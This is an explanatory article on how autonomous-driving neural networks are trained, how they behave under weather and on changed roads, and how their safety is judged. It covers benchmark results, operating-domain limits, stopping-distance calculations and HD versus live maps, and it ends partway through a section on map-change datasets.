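# How learned driving software adapts to weather and changed roads, and how its safety is judged

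## How driving software is trained, and three ways it can adapt

Driverless cars and the more capable driver-assistance systems run on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose outputs depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights step by step until its outputs fit recorded or simulated driving. Waymo's driverless taxis carry no human supervisor, while a Tesla owner using FSD (Supervised) has to watch the road and stay ready to take over. In both cars, a trained network turns sensor readings into a path, and both eventually meet conditions that were rare in the training data, such as slush, low sun on wet asphalt, a flooded underpass, or a lane that a road crew moved overnight. Judging the software's safety means judging how it will handle such conditions, and nobody can test every case beforehand.

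### From sensor data to a braking decision

A car is travelling at 50 km/h in rain when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 35 metres ahead. The car's camera records colour and shape through any water on the lens. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to measure the distance to each surface they hit. Radar uses radio waves to measure both distance and how fast objects are approaching. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera.

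In a staged design, separate pieces of software handle these readings in turn. Perception comes first and produces a list of objects. The entry for the pedestrian might be "person, 35 metres ahead, 1.5 metres left of the car's path, walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second". Prediction then adds what each object might do next, for example that the pedestrian will probably keep walking but may stop. The planner scores candidate paths for the car on collision risk, legality and comfort, and passes the best one to a controller that works the brakes.

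Rain affects the planner's calculation as well as the image. If the brakes take half a second to act, the stopping distance is 0.5*v* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed (13.9 metres per second here) and *a* is the deceleration that the tyres allow. With an assumed *a* of 7 m/s² on dry asphalt, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. With 4 m/s² in the wet, it needs about 31. The planner could therefore delay braking for a full second on the dry road and still stop the car short of the pedestrian, but in the rain it could delay for less than a third of a second. If spray causes the perception network to leave her off the list for that long, the planner treats the road as empty, and better planning would not help.

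An engineer can at least find that fault afterwards, because the log will contain a list with no pedestrian on it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, consider this ease of debugging the main advantage of separate stages. They object that the stages have different aims. Engineers typically tune a detector for its average precision over all objects, whereas planning depends on the few objects that matter for the next three seconds. Errors also compound from one stage to the next.

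An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one function trained as a whole. Chen and colleagues define it as a fully differentiable program that takes in raw sensor data and puts out a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that the training software can calculate how a small change to each weight in the system would change the error in the final path, then make small adjustments to all the weights together. For the pedestrian in the rain, the model takes in camera pixels and lidar points and puts out a braking path. The design doesn't require an intermediate step that labels the pedestrian as a person. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes an example with a very simple interface. EMMA, a Waymo research model, takes images, a command such as "turn left" and a text record of the car's recent motion, and returns a series of future positions.

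The two designs overlap, though. An end-to-end model can also produce object lists and maps as intermediate outputs, and Chen and colleagues point out that several of the best research systems keep recognisable modules but train them jointly.

### What the companies have built

Waymo's current design takes that middle ground. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two encoders, networks that condense raw data into a form other networks can use. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, which handles scenes that need interpretation. The company's example is a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear, where the car should turn round. Both encoders feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Training signals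 run through the whole system, as in an end-to-end model, but the system also produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts. A separate onboard validation layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

Waymo and its rivals disagree mainly about that layer. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that a purely end-to-end design falls short of the safety standard Waymo needs for a fleet of its size. He argues that even the best models sometimes produce confident nonsense, and a car can't undo a mistake and try again. Waymo has tried end-to-end systems, but its argument would be stronger if it disclosed the results of those trials and how often the validation layer overrules the driver. It also describes the layer as "AI-based", so the same strange scene might fool both. Axios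 notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in the standards it recommends to everyone, because it has a long head start on them.

Tesla argues the opposite. In October 2025 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, published a defence of end-to-end training. According to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Tesla regards the split into perception, prediction and planning as cumbersome and limiting. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy as saying, "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs." Gradients are the error calculations described above. One of his examples is whether to drive around a puddle. A programmer writing rules would have to weigh the splash against the risk of leaving the lane, whereas a trained network can learn the balance from how people drove.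 This is a fair point about puddles, but it doesn't show how the same network would behave in front of water half a metre deep, which few recorded drivers will have entered.

Wayve, a British company that supplies carmakers, agrees with Tesla. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that he wants one large network that the company can adapt quickly to each customer's use, instead of a separate network for each application. Nvidia built an early end-to-end prototype a decade ago. Its Alpamayo-R1 of 2025 is one of a newer family, vision-language-action models, which connect reasoning about a scene to the choice of a driving action. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, treat this family as the stage after end-to-end models, needing its own guardrails to keep the reasoning consistent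 with traffic rules.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert, usually a human driver. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the data are pairs (*s*, *a*), where *s* is a situation and *a* is the action the expert took in it. Training looks for weights *θ* that minimise the average of ℓ(π_θ(*s*), *a*), where π_θ(*s*) is the network's action and ℓ measures its distance from the expert's. The method is attractive because no one has to define good driving. Chen and colleagues describe two weaknesses. The first is that the method treats each moment as independent, although a small steering error moves the car slightly off the expert's line, where there is less data and the next error tends to be larger. One remedy is to let the network drive, collect the situations that result, and add the expert's correct actions for them to the training set.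 The second weakness is causal confusion. In recorded data, a car that is already slowing usually goes on slowing, so a network can score well by continuing whatever the car was doing, even if it makes little use of the reason for slowing, such as a pedestrian.

In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error. A reward function scores the result of each action, adding points for progress and subtracting many for collisions, and training shifts the weights towards actions that score higher. Some of the trials are dangerous, so nearly all of this training happens in simulation. It also needs far more data than imitation does, and the reward must be chosen carefully because simple rewards can encourage risky driving. In the August 2024 revision of their survey, Chen and colleagues wrote that no one had shown end-to-end training by reinforcement alone to be competitive with imitation,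 though reinforcement had worked as a finishing step on networks already trained by imitation. By December 2025, however, Waymo was describing reinforcement learning in simulation as the inner loop of its driver's training. Waymo doesn't specify how much imitation comes first, so the two statements may conflict less than they seem to.

### When the road differs from the training data

A trained network is reliable, at best, in conditions like those in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones it now operates in. Suppose most of the recorded braking took place on dry roads. In rain, the inputs look different because headlights smear across the asphalt and spray blurs outlines. The right action also changes, since the car must brake ten metres sooner. Roadworks can cause a different kind of shift. When road crews put out cones that lead traffic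 across an old painted line, the paint looks the same as it did in the training images, but the correct path now crosses the line instead of staying inside it. More rain footage would help with the first case but not the second.

Developers limit their risk by declaring an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, light, speeds and places in which a system is designed to drive. For instance, a driverless service might exclude snow from its ODD and suspend rides when it snows.

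The meaning of an ODD depends on who is responsible for the driving. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within its ODD, with nobody supervising from the driver's seat. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human watches and remains responsible. Under the UN rules on driver assistance, published in the European Union's law database EUR-Lex, only an automated system can, by definition, manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD without further input from the driver. Engineers often use a numbered scale, on which level 2 is assistance and levels 3 to 5 are automated driving.

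Product names can obscure the difference between driver assistance and self-driving. When the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) in 2026, its official Bernd van Nieuwenhoven stressed that the system is driver assistance despite its name (Reuters, *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*, 2026). RDW also warns that the European and American versions run different software and are not comparable one to one. A crash record from Texas is therefore weak evidence about a car in Utrecht, and the difference in weather weakens it further.

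### Three ways to adapt, and the belief that each car learns

Driving software can respond to an unfamiliar condition while its weights stay fixed, because its output changes with its input. If the training data contained enough wet roads, the software brakes earlier when the asphalt looks wet than when it looks dry, using the same weights. New map data can also change how a car drives. Waymo treats its detailed maps as another input, like a sensor, and updates them continuously, so a car may handle a junction better on Tuesday than it did on Monday with no change to the network, which a passenger could easily mistake for learning.

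Retraining changes the software's weights outside the car. The developer collects driving data, trains a new version, tests it and sends it to the cars wirelessly, as an over-the-air update. Every car that installs the new version gets the same improvements and new mistakes.

Test-time adaptation changes some of the network's weights in the car during driving, using unlabelled sensor data. It could in principle react to a snowstorm within minutes, whereas an update has to be built and approved first. However, the network on the road then differs slightly from the one the developer tested.

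Waymo, Tesla and Motional, another developer of driverless cars, improve their driving software by retraining it. Many people believe that each car learns as it drives, in the way a new driver does, and company language encourages this belief. "With every mile our autonomous vehicles drive, our AI models can learn and improve," wrote Waymo (2024). Tesla has a process called "Fleet Learning", and Motional has a "Continuous Learning Framework". Motional's *Technically Speaking* breaks its framework into searching fleet data for rare cases, labelling them, retraining the models and evaluating the result. Tesla's cars process camera data on board and receive improvements through software updates, according to WhichEV's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Supervised edges closer to Europe* (2026). At Waymo, the large models that do most of the learning are too big to run in a vehicle, so the company trains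 smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. It releases new driving software only after simulation and a safety review.

Regulation supports the same conclusion. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a document on AI in regulated automotive safety systems. According to the summary, these systems do not learn incrementally in the field, and a retrained model counts as a new version that needs fresh verification, validation and assessment. This is evidence of how the regulated industry is supposed to work, but it doesn't show what any particular car does.

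So the belief is very probably wrong for the cars now on sale or carrying passengers. The public record doesn't support a firmer conclusion, because even Waymo, which has disclosed more about its architecture than the other companies, never states outright that the weights on board are frozen between updates. Its posts also leave out the share of training data that comes from rain or snow, the size of the onboard models and how often a new version goes out. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) described the December post as revealing "a little more" of the company's proprietary methods, which seems about right. An outsider can't tell from these documents whether a particular car's software has had much training in snow.

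### Why testing cannot settle the matter alone

In conventional software, an engineer writes a requirement ("if the door is open, do not start the motor"), someone codes it, and a tester can trace the code back to the requirement. A driving network has no specific code for a pedestrian behind a van in the rain at dusk. Its developer can write down the goal of not hitting the pedestrian, but the behaviour meant to achieve it is spread across all the network's weights, so the developer has to run the network on a scene to find out how it responds.

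Each test is therefore only a sample of the possible scenes. Suppose that ten features of a scene matter, such as rain, light, speed and the pedestrian's clothing, and that each can take ten values. That makes ten billion combinations, which would take about 317 years to test at one per second. Faster simulation would shorten this, but ten values only roughly represent something continuous like rain, and the list of ten features may leave out others that matter on the road. Networks do generalise to scenes between those tested, but there is no guarantee of how far.

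Regulators know about the gap. In March 2025, Britain presented a proposal to the UN's vehicle-standards forum on behalf of itself and Germany. As GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* summarises it, approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. The forum set up a working group, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the group's April 2026 draft lists risks at every stage from specification to monitoring in use.

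Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks whether a system that meets them is fit for its intended use on real roads. For learned driving software, much of the work shifts from verification to validation because the requirements cannot list the situations it will face. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, defines a safety case as the structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to release.

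The first global rules for automated driving systems were adopted in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe), and keep monitoring the vehicles after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The rules set no single performance figure that a car must reach, so an assessor has to decide whether the safety case holds for roads and weather the tests did not cover.

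## Measuring the effect of weather and setting operating limits

Bad weather shortens the distance at which a car can detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. A developer who has measured both effects can work out how fast the car may drive in given conditions, and when it should not drive at all. However, most published measurements use clear-weather recordings with snow or fog added by software, so developers need to be careful when using them to set limits for real roads.

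### How weather affects sensors and tyres

Fog is the easiest case to calculate. Its droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter stray light towards it, so the object fades into grey. At distance *d*, the fraction of the original contrast that remains is e^(−*βd*), where *β* measures how strongly the fog scatters light. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes *β* about 3 divided by the visibility. If visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 60 metres away keeps about 17% of the original contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, to the pedestrian and back, so only about 3% of the energy that would return in clear air reaches the sensor. Some droplets also scatter light straight back, and the lidar may then record a surface that isn't there.

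Radar works far better in fog because its wavelength, about 4 millimetres for a typical car radar, is hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet. Raindrops are closer to that wavelength in size, so heavy rain weakens and scatters the signal. Radar also gives a coarser picture than the other sensors, so it may detect an object 60 metres ahead without showing whether it is a person or a bin.

Much of rain's interference with sensors comes after it has landed. A drop on the camera lens bends the light and smears part of the image. The film of water on the road acts as a mirror, which doubles headlights, hides lane paint and deflects lidar pulses away from the car, so parts of the road are missing from the lidar data. Lorries throw up spray that can be denser than the rain, and they continue to do so after the rain stops. Low sun, especially on wet asphalt, saturates the camera's pixels and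 hides whatever is in that part of the image. It also adds background light that makes lidar pulses harder to detect.

Snow combines several of these problems. According to *S2R-Bench* (2025), a comparison of real and simulated bad weather, airborne snow absorbs and scatters the lidar's laser beam, and reflections from the flakes add noise to the data. Snow also sticks to the sensors, as mud does. Aksoy's *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving?* shows a road test in which wet, sticky snow badly degraded a car's lidar and camera within 8.5 seconds. The radar degraded more gradually.

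The same weather also reduces tyre grip. The friction coefficient *μ* is the largest braking force the tyres can apply divided by the car's weight. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, gives *μ* as 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt.

### How planners perform in artificial weather

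To measure the effect on driving, researchers usually run a trained planner twice over the same recorded drives, once with the original images and once with artificial weather added. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, did this with six end-to-end planners on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving. They set fog, snow and brightness to the highest of five severity levels. Their path error is the average distance between the planned positions and those the human driver actually reached, over the next one to three seconds. Their collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have run into the recorded position of another road user. For five of the planners, the clean and weather scores are directly comparable:

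| Planner | Clean | Fog | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m, 1.61% | 5.77 m, 5.38% | 7.69 m, 6.58% | 4.06 m, 2.42% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m, 0.29% | 1.03 m, 0.32% | 1.18 m, 0.97% | 0.98 m, 0.33% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 m, 0.07% | 0.63 m, 0.12% | 0.97 m, 0.44% | 0.60 m, 0.12% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m, 0.08% | 0.62 m, 0.12% | 1.03 m, 0.40% | 0.75 m, 0.20% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m, 0.18% | 0.64 m, 0.36% | 0.64 m, 0.53% | 0.66 m, 0.26% |

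Snow multiplied the collision rate by roughly three to six. For some planners, path error increased much less. CoIRL-AD's collision rate nearly tripled in snow, but its path error rose by only one centimetre. Because path error is an average, it can barely change even when a few plans go badly wrong.

Other studies have found the same split. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), UniAD and a similar planner, VAD, kept low path errors in all six scenarios, but their collision measure rose to 907.69% in extreme weather. This is a relative score, not the share of drives that end in a crash. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *RoCA* (2025) retrained a planner called SparseDrive-S on low-light images with the correct paths supplied. Its path error fell from 0.577 to 0.547 metres, while its collision rate rose from 0.145% to 0.228%. Choosing between the two versions on path error alone would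 therefore favour the one with more collisions, although the rise amounts to only a handful of plans on the roughly 6,000 frames of the nuScenes validation set and may be chance.

Position errors can do more harm than snow on the images. When Fang and colleagues combined motion blur with random errors of about 1 metre in position and 2 degrees in heading, UniAD's collision rate was 1.30%, compared with 0.97% in snow. Position errors matter in winter because snow can bury the kerbs and lane markings that a car uses to locate itself.

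A planner's score in clear conditions is a poor guide to how many points it will lose when conditions worsen. Fang and colleagues also tested seven planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores safety, progress and comfort out of 100, using heavy image noise instead of weather. On clean images, all seven scored between 87 and 92. With noise, DriveVLA-W0 lost one point and LTF lost more than 13. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports a similar result for perception alone, based on tests of 30 models that convert camera images into a view of the road from above. Models with similar scores on clean data reacted differently to each kind of damage. For example, one coped well with a failed camera and another with snow.

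The ranking of weather conditions also depends on the software that generates them. In Fang and colleagues' tests, SparseDrive's collision rate was about four times as high in snow (0.49%) as in fog (0.12%). *GraphWorld* (2026) used another set of corruptions on nuScenes and reported a lower rate for SparseDrive in snow (0.30%) than in fog (0.36%). The studies may differ in severity and scoring details, but a developer who had read only one of them could easily prioritize the wrong weather condition.

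*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, which writes a short explanation with each planned path, on 1,996 recorded scenarios with artificial fog added to the images. In heavy fog, equivalent to a visibility of about 100 metres, the average path error over 6.4 seconds rose only from 2.00 to 2.09 metres. However, 47% of the plans differed by more than 5 metres from the plan the model made from the clear images.

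Heavy fog made the planner much less steady, but the second figure doesn't mean that it would have left its lane in half the scenarios. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work at Nvidia, describe deviations of this size as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. But their measure combines the gaps at all 64 points of the path, as the square root of the summed squares, so a total of 5 metres can mean a gap of about 60 centimetres at each point. Nearly 19% of plans also deviated by that much when the researchers added noise too faint to have a measurable effect on accuracy.

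### Two ways to fail when the cameras do

Delcore's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, looked more closely at how planners fail. It compares UniAD and ST-P3 under 24 conditions, which include weather, lighting, image distortions and sensor failures. Delcore replaced path error with a "Total Risk" score, which combines measures of an incident's severity based on time, distance and impact.

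When sensors failed, such as when a camera crashed, UniAD stopped detecting anything, while ST-P3 produced noisy detections of objects that were not there. Missing detections may let the car drive on, as with the pedestrian lost in spray, whereas phantom objects may make it brake or swerve unnecessarily. An alarm that reacts to a sudden loss of detections would catch UniAD's fault but miss ST-P3's. Delcore concludes that each architecture needs its own safety measures.

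The thesis also includes a separate model that uses the planner's internal outputs to predict how much the risk has risen. When Delcore trained this predictor on severe conditions, it worked reliably on milder ones, but training it on mild conditions and applying it to severe ones "fails catastrophically". Although this result concerns the predictor and not the planners, it is a reason to be wary of extrapolating from tests in drizzle to performance in a blizzard.

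### What artificial weather and open-loop scores leave out

The artificial weather in these tests is often crude. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) describes a typical method. The software makes snow from random noise, which it blurs to suggest movement and blends with the photograph. It makes rain from blurred streaks and fog from a layer of fractal noise. This tests whether a network can interpret a scene partly hidden by the pattern, but the road stays dry, the lorry ahead throws up no spray, and the other drivers in the recording do not slow down.

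The human driver in the recording was not slowing down either, and researchers score the planner by how closely it matches the human's path. A planner that sensibly slowed in fog would therefore score worse than one that kept its speed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept that part of the rise in error could reflect appropriate caution. They also note that their software degraded each frame independently, whereas real degradation persists across frames. Mud on a lens, for example, hides the same part of the view until someone cleans it off.

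*FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, quantifies fog more carefully, with three calibrated densities for camera and lidar. Its developers deliberately did not degrade the radar data, so a comparison of sensors on this dataset would unfairly favor radar. They advise checking any result against measurements in real fog.

Open-loop testing also cannot show how a planner's errors build up, because the recorded car follows the human driver's path whatever the planner proposes. A planner that drifts 20 centimetres every second therefore never reaches the kerb. NAVSIM has a similar limitation because, as *Driving on Memory* (2026) explains, it asks for a single four-second plan and never shows the planner the result. Bench2Drive runs closed-loop tests on 220 simulated routes, supplying new sensor data after every planning step. *DriveE2E* (2025) found that open-loop and closed-loop tests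 ranked UniAD and VAD differently, so the choice of method can change which planner looks better.

Closed-loop results with damaged sensors are scarcer. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 36 simulated routes with faults such as mud on the lens, flare, low light and a partly blocked lidar. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. TransFuser, a well-known system that combines camera and lidar, scored 32.1 with a damaged camera, 36.4 with a damaged lidar and 24.5 with both damaged.

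When only the camera was damaged, a simpler system that gave the camera and lidar equal weight scored 14.7, while a system with no lidar scored 18.4. The difference is smaller than the spread between runs, so it doesn't show that the lidar made things worse. But there is no sign that the intact lidar compensated for the damaged camera in this design, so developers who rely on redundancy need to test how their software combines the sensors.

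### Real weather and weather halls

Real recordings avoid the problem of artificial snow. ACDC pairs street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness with clear-weather photographs of the same places. The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC) contains recordings of winter driving in Ontario, and Boreas contains camera, lidar and radar recordings of a Toronto route driven repeatedly through the seasons. Matching places is useful because weather is rarely the only thing that changes between two recordings. If the cars in the heavy-snow recordings happen to be closer than those in the light-snow recordings, detection can appear to improve as the snow gets worse.

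Benchmarks such as *RoboBEV* (2023) for cameras and Robo3D for lidar apply artificial damage instead, partly because this keeps everything else constant. RoboBEV's eight kinds of damage make up one version of a test set called nuScenes-C. Its developers concede that eight kinds cannot cover the unpredictable conditions of real driving. (GraphWorld's test set has the same name but 27 kinds of damage, so scores on "nuScenes-C" are not always comparable.)

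ROADVIEW, a four-year European research project with a budget of €9.7 million, tested in both real winter conditions and artificial weather. Its team presented the results on 19 August 2026 at a test centre in Roding, Germany. CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* (2026) says the centre's weather hall can produce up to 120 millimetres of rain per hour and fog that cuts visibility to about seven metres. Engineers can repeat the same downpour there after every software change, which is impossible in a road test.

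Rain made in a hall can be unrealistic, however, because a sprinkler can match the hourly total of a natural storm with drops of a different size and speed. This matters for lidar because the drops along its path affect a pulse, rather than the hourly total. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes a way to assess how credible simulated rainfall is along that path. ROADVIEW's outdoor rain facility used buckets to collect the water, a disdrometer to measure the drops and an anemometer to measure the wind.

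ROADVIEW's software removes lidar points that come from rain, fog or snow, and the published gains are modest. CCAM reports that it improved scene labelling by about 5% and object detection by up to 2%. These figures measure perception, not how often a car would brake in time. The project's coordinator, Eren Aksoy, describes the outcome as an advance from mainly fair-weather operation "toward reliable performance" in snow, rain and fog, but these two figures are not enough to support that claim.

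The project's new datasets may be the more lasting contribution. Snowy Scenes contains more than 22,000 synchronised sensor samples from Finland. According to Aksoy's presentation, they come from 14.4 kilometres of driving. That is an average of one sample every 65 centimetres, so many must show nearly the same piece of road. The larger dataset planned next covers about 800 kilometres and includes rain and fog.

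### From measurements to an operational design domain

An ODD is useful only if someone can check whether the car is inside it. "No heavy rain" is hard to check, but an instrument can test for "no more than 10 millimetres per hour". The international standard ISO 34503 and the British specification BSI PAS 1883 list the attributes that an ODD can specify. They don't specify what a particular car can handle, so developers have to set the limits from measurements of that car.

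OpenODD, a format from the standards body ASAM, sorts the attributes into scenery (such as road types), environment (such as weather and lighting) and dynamic objects (such as other vehicles). *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that an OpenODD definition can be restrictive, excluding anything it doesn't mention, or permissive, including it. If the developer forgot to mention freezing rain, the car would be allowed to drive in it only under a permissive definition.

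The main weather attributes are rain rate, visibility, surface friction and light, and none of them can replace the others. Rain rate is easy to measure but can be zero while the road is still wet and lorries are throwing up spray. Visibility in metres relates more directly to what a camera can detect, though it may differ from the distance at which a particular network recognises a dark-clothed pedestrian. Friction determines how hard the vehicle can brake. A limit on light has to cover glare as well as darkness, so it must include the height and direction of the sun.

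All four vary over short distances. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) therefore defines a "local operational domain", the set of values measured at one place and time. A city-wide reading of 5 millimetres of rain per hour may miss a cloudburst over one junction.

Many of the planner tests above can't supply limits in these units. "Snow, severity five" doesn't correspond to any particular visibility or rate of snowfall, so an operator can't compare it with a weather report. Results from a weather hall, or from fog calibrated to a visibility of 100 metres, are easier to use.

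Vassilev and colleagues propose a test of whether a stop sign is detected early enough for a car to brake. They ran five widely used object detectors on a simulated approach to the sign, and used recordings from a real vehicle as a qualitative check. To pass, the detectors' average confidence in the sign must reach a set threshold while the car is still farther away than its stopping distance. Fog and low sun reduced the detectors' performance most, and the effect grew with distance. Developers could apply the same test to pedestrians or stopped cars, using the network that will drive the car.

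With friction in place of a fixed deceleration, the earlier stopping-distance formula becomes 0.5*v* + *v*²/(2*μg*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with the same half-second delay, a car needs about 58 metres at *μ* = 0.7 and about 172 metres at *μ* = 0.2. Suppose that the car can detect an obstacle only 60 metres ahead. On the dry road it can just keep its speed. At *μ* = 0.2 it has to slow to about 14.4 metres per second, or 52 km/h. The same formula gives a top speed for other combinations:

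| Detection distance | *μ* = 0.7 | *μ* = 0.4 | *μ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 62 km/h | 49 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 60 m | 92 km/h | 71 km/h | 52 km/h |
| 100 m | 122 km/h | 94 km/h | 68 km/h |

These speeds leave no safety margin, and they assume a stationary obstacle and a level road. The half-second delay is also optimistic, since Vassilev and colleagues cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated cars tested in California. A delay of 0.9 seconds lowers the 52 km/h in the table to about 49, but an error in the friction estimate has a larger effect.

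With a table like this, the ODD can lower the car's speed limit as conditions worsen instead of only allowing or forbidding driving. But the limit can be too low for some roads. A car that can safely do only 36 km/h may be a hazard on a motorway where other traffic is doing 90, and the operator should then close that road to it even though it could still stop in time.

No operator appears to publish its thresholds, but operators have to make the decision on at least two timescales. Before each hour of service, the operator can compare each district's forecast with the ODD. If snow is due at four o'clock and the longest trips take 40 minutes, the cars should stop accepting those trips well before twenty past three. During the hour, weather stations and the cars report actual conditions, and the operator can close a district where the weather has worsened. It makes sense to require a period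 of steady improvement before reopening, so that the service doesn't switch on and off with every shower.

Wet snow can cover a lidar in seconds, so the car needs an onboard check as well as the hourly decision. ROADVIEW's test system estimates slipperiness and visibility during the drive and triggers a safe stop if either is outside the ODD limits.

Those estimates come from the system whose safety is in question. ROADVIEW estimates visibility from lidar, which fog and snow degrade, and slipperiness from sensors that include lidar and cameras. Suppose the car estimates *μ* at 0.2 and drives at 52 km/h with 60 metres of visibility, but the true value is 0.15. It would need about 78 metres to stop, so it would hit an obstacle first detected at 60 metres at about 26 km/h. If the friction estimate were right but the car could detect the obstacle only 45 metres ahead, the collision would happen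 at about 28 km/h. In both cases, the car would have logged itself as inside its ODD until it braked.

An assessor therefore needs to know how wrong the estimates can be, and whether they tend to overestimate friction or visibility in the weather where accuracy matters most. The developer can measure this by driving over surfaces of known friction and comparing the car's visibility readings with those from a separate instrument. Once the car is in service, weather stations and roadside sensors can provide another check, but only on roads that have them.

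## Keeping up with roads that have changed

A road crew can change a street overnight while the weather stays within the ODD's limits. Driving software gets the road's layout from a detailed map that the developer made earlier and stored in the car, and from a network that infers the layout from sensor data during the drive. Both can be wrong about a changed road, often in different ways.

### Stored maps and live maps

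A high-definition (HD) map stores the positions of lane lines, kerbs, crossings, signs and traffic lights to within centimetres. To make one, Waymo's staff drive sensor-equipped cars down every street, and the company processes the lidar data into a map, adds details such as speed limits, and tests the result before the fleet receives it (Waymo, 2020). Waymo still maps each area in detail before starting service there.

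The car works out its position by matching sensor data to the map, so it can look up lanes hidden round a bend or behind a lorry. The map also supplies rules that are hard to infer from the street. In San Francisco, for instance, cars may not exceed 10 mph when passing a bus stopped near a marked "Safety Zone", and Waymo stores these zones in its map.

HD maps made in advance are hard to keep up to date. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that people have to annotate the road by hand and check the result, and that nobody can yet reliably detect every later change. Its researchers could not get a valid map even for a construction area on their own campus. A live map avoids this work because the network keeps redrawing the road from current sensor data. According to *MapNeXt* (2024), companies increasingly want to "trade perception for HD map". However, a live map may miss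 a lane hidden by a lorry, and it may be wrong in places unlike those in the training data.

Suppose a crew moves a lane line one metre to the left and grinds off the old paint. The centre of the lane beside it shifts by half a metre, so a car that follows its stored map will drive half a metre off centre. A live map will probably show the new line, unless the network mistakes the scar left by the old one for a lane line.

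At a new junction, the stored map still shows an unbroken kerb, so it gives the planner no lane to turn into and no indication that traffic may come from the side. A live map may include the opening once it comes into view, but that is too late to plan a route through it. The live map also won't show who has to give way unless the network interprets the signs.

When a crew closes a lane with cones, the paint doesn't change, so a stored map and a live one can both show the lane markings correctly and still miss the closure. Live-mapping networks typically output lane dividers, road edges and crossings, so a separate detector has to find the cones, and the planner has to treat them as closing the lane.

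### When the map and the sensors disagree

Conflicts between the sensors and the map are easy to resolve when the sensors detect an unmapped object in the car's path. HERE Technologies (2017), which makes maps for automated cars, says that object detection always has priority and the car stops. Conflicts over lane lines are harder because the sensors may be wrong, for example when snow covers the paint. Waymo's cars compare sensor data with the stored map and can reroute when they detect a change. If there is no other route, or the car is already in the altered lane, the planner has to choose a path through. Slowing down gives the sensors more time before the car commits to a path.

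Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, warn that a planner that treats the map as a fixed constraint can make confident but wrong assumptions. An alternative is to feed the old map into the live-mapping network along with the sensor data. *Mind the map!* (2023) does this and alters the maps used in training, so that the network has to learn when to correct them. A network trained this way may still rely too heavily on the old map if real changes look different from the artificial ones. *MapGCLR* (2026) lists several later systems that take outdated or simpler maps as input, and another, HRMapNet, that stores what the sensors recorded on earlier drives.

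### Detecting an outdated map

Lambert and Hays built the first public dataset of real map changes, known as TbV, by searching more than nine months of records from a self-driving fleet. It contains 1,043 recordings from six US cities, averaging 54 seconds each. More than 200 include a real change, such as a new lane layout or a missing crossing. This data let them check how well training on artificial changes works.

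Real changes were so scarce that the researchers saved them for validation and testing. For training, they altered correct maps in six ways, for example by deleting a crossing or changing a line's colour. The network receives a camera image and a picture of the map drawn from the same viewpoint, and predicts whether the two match.

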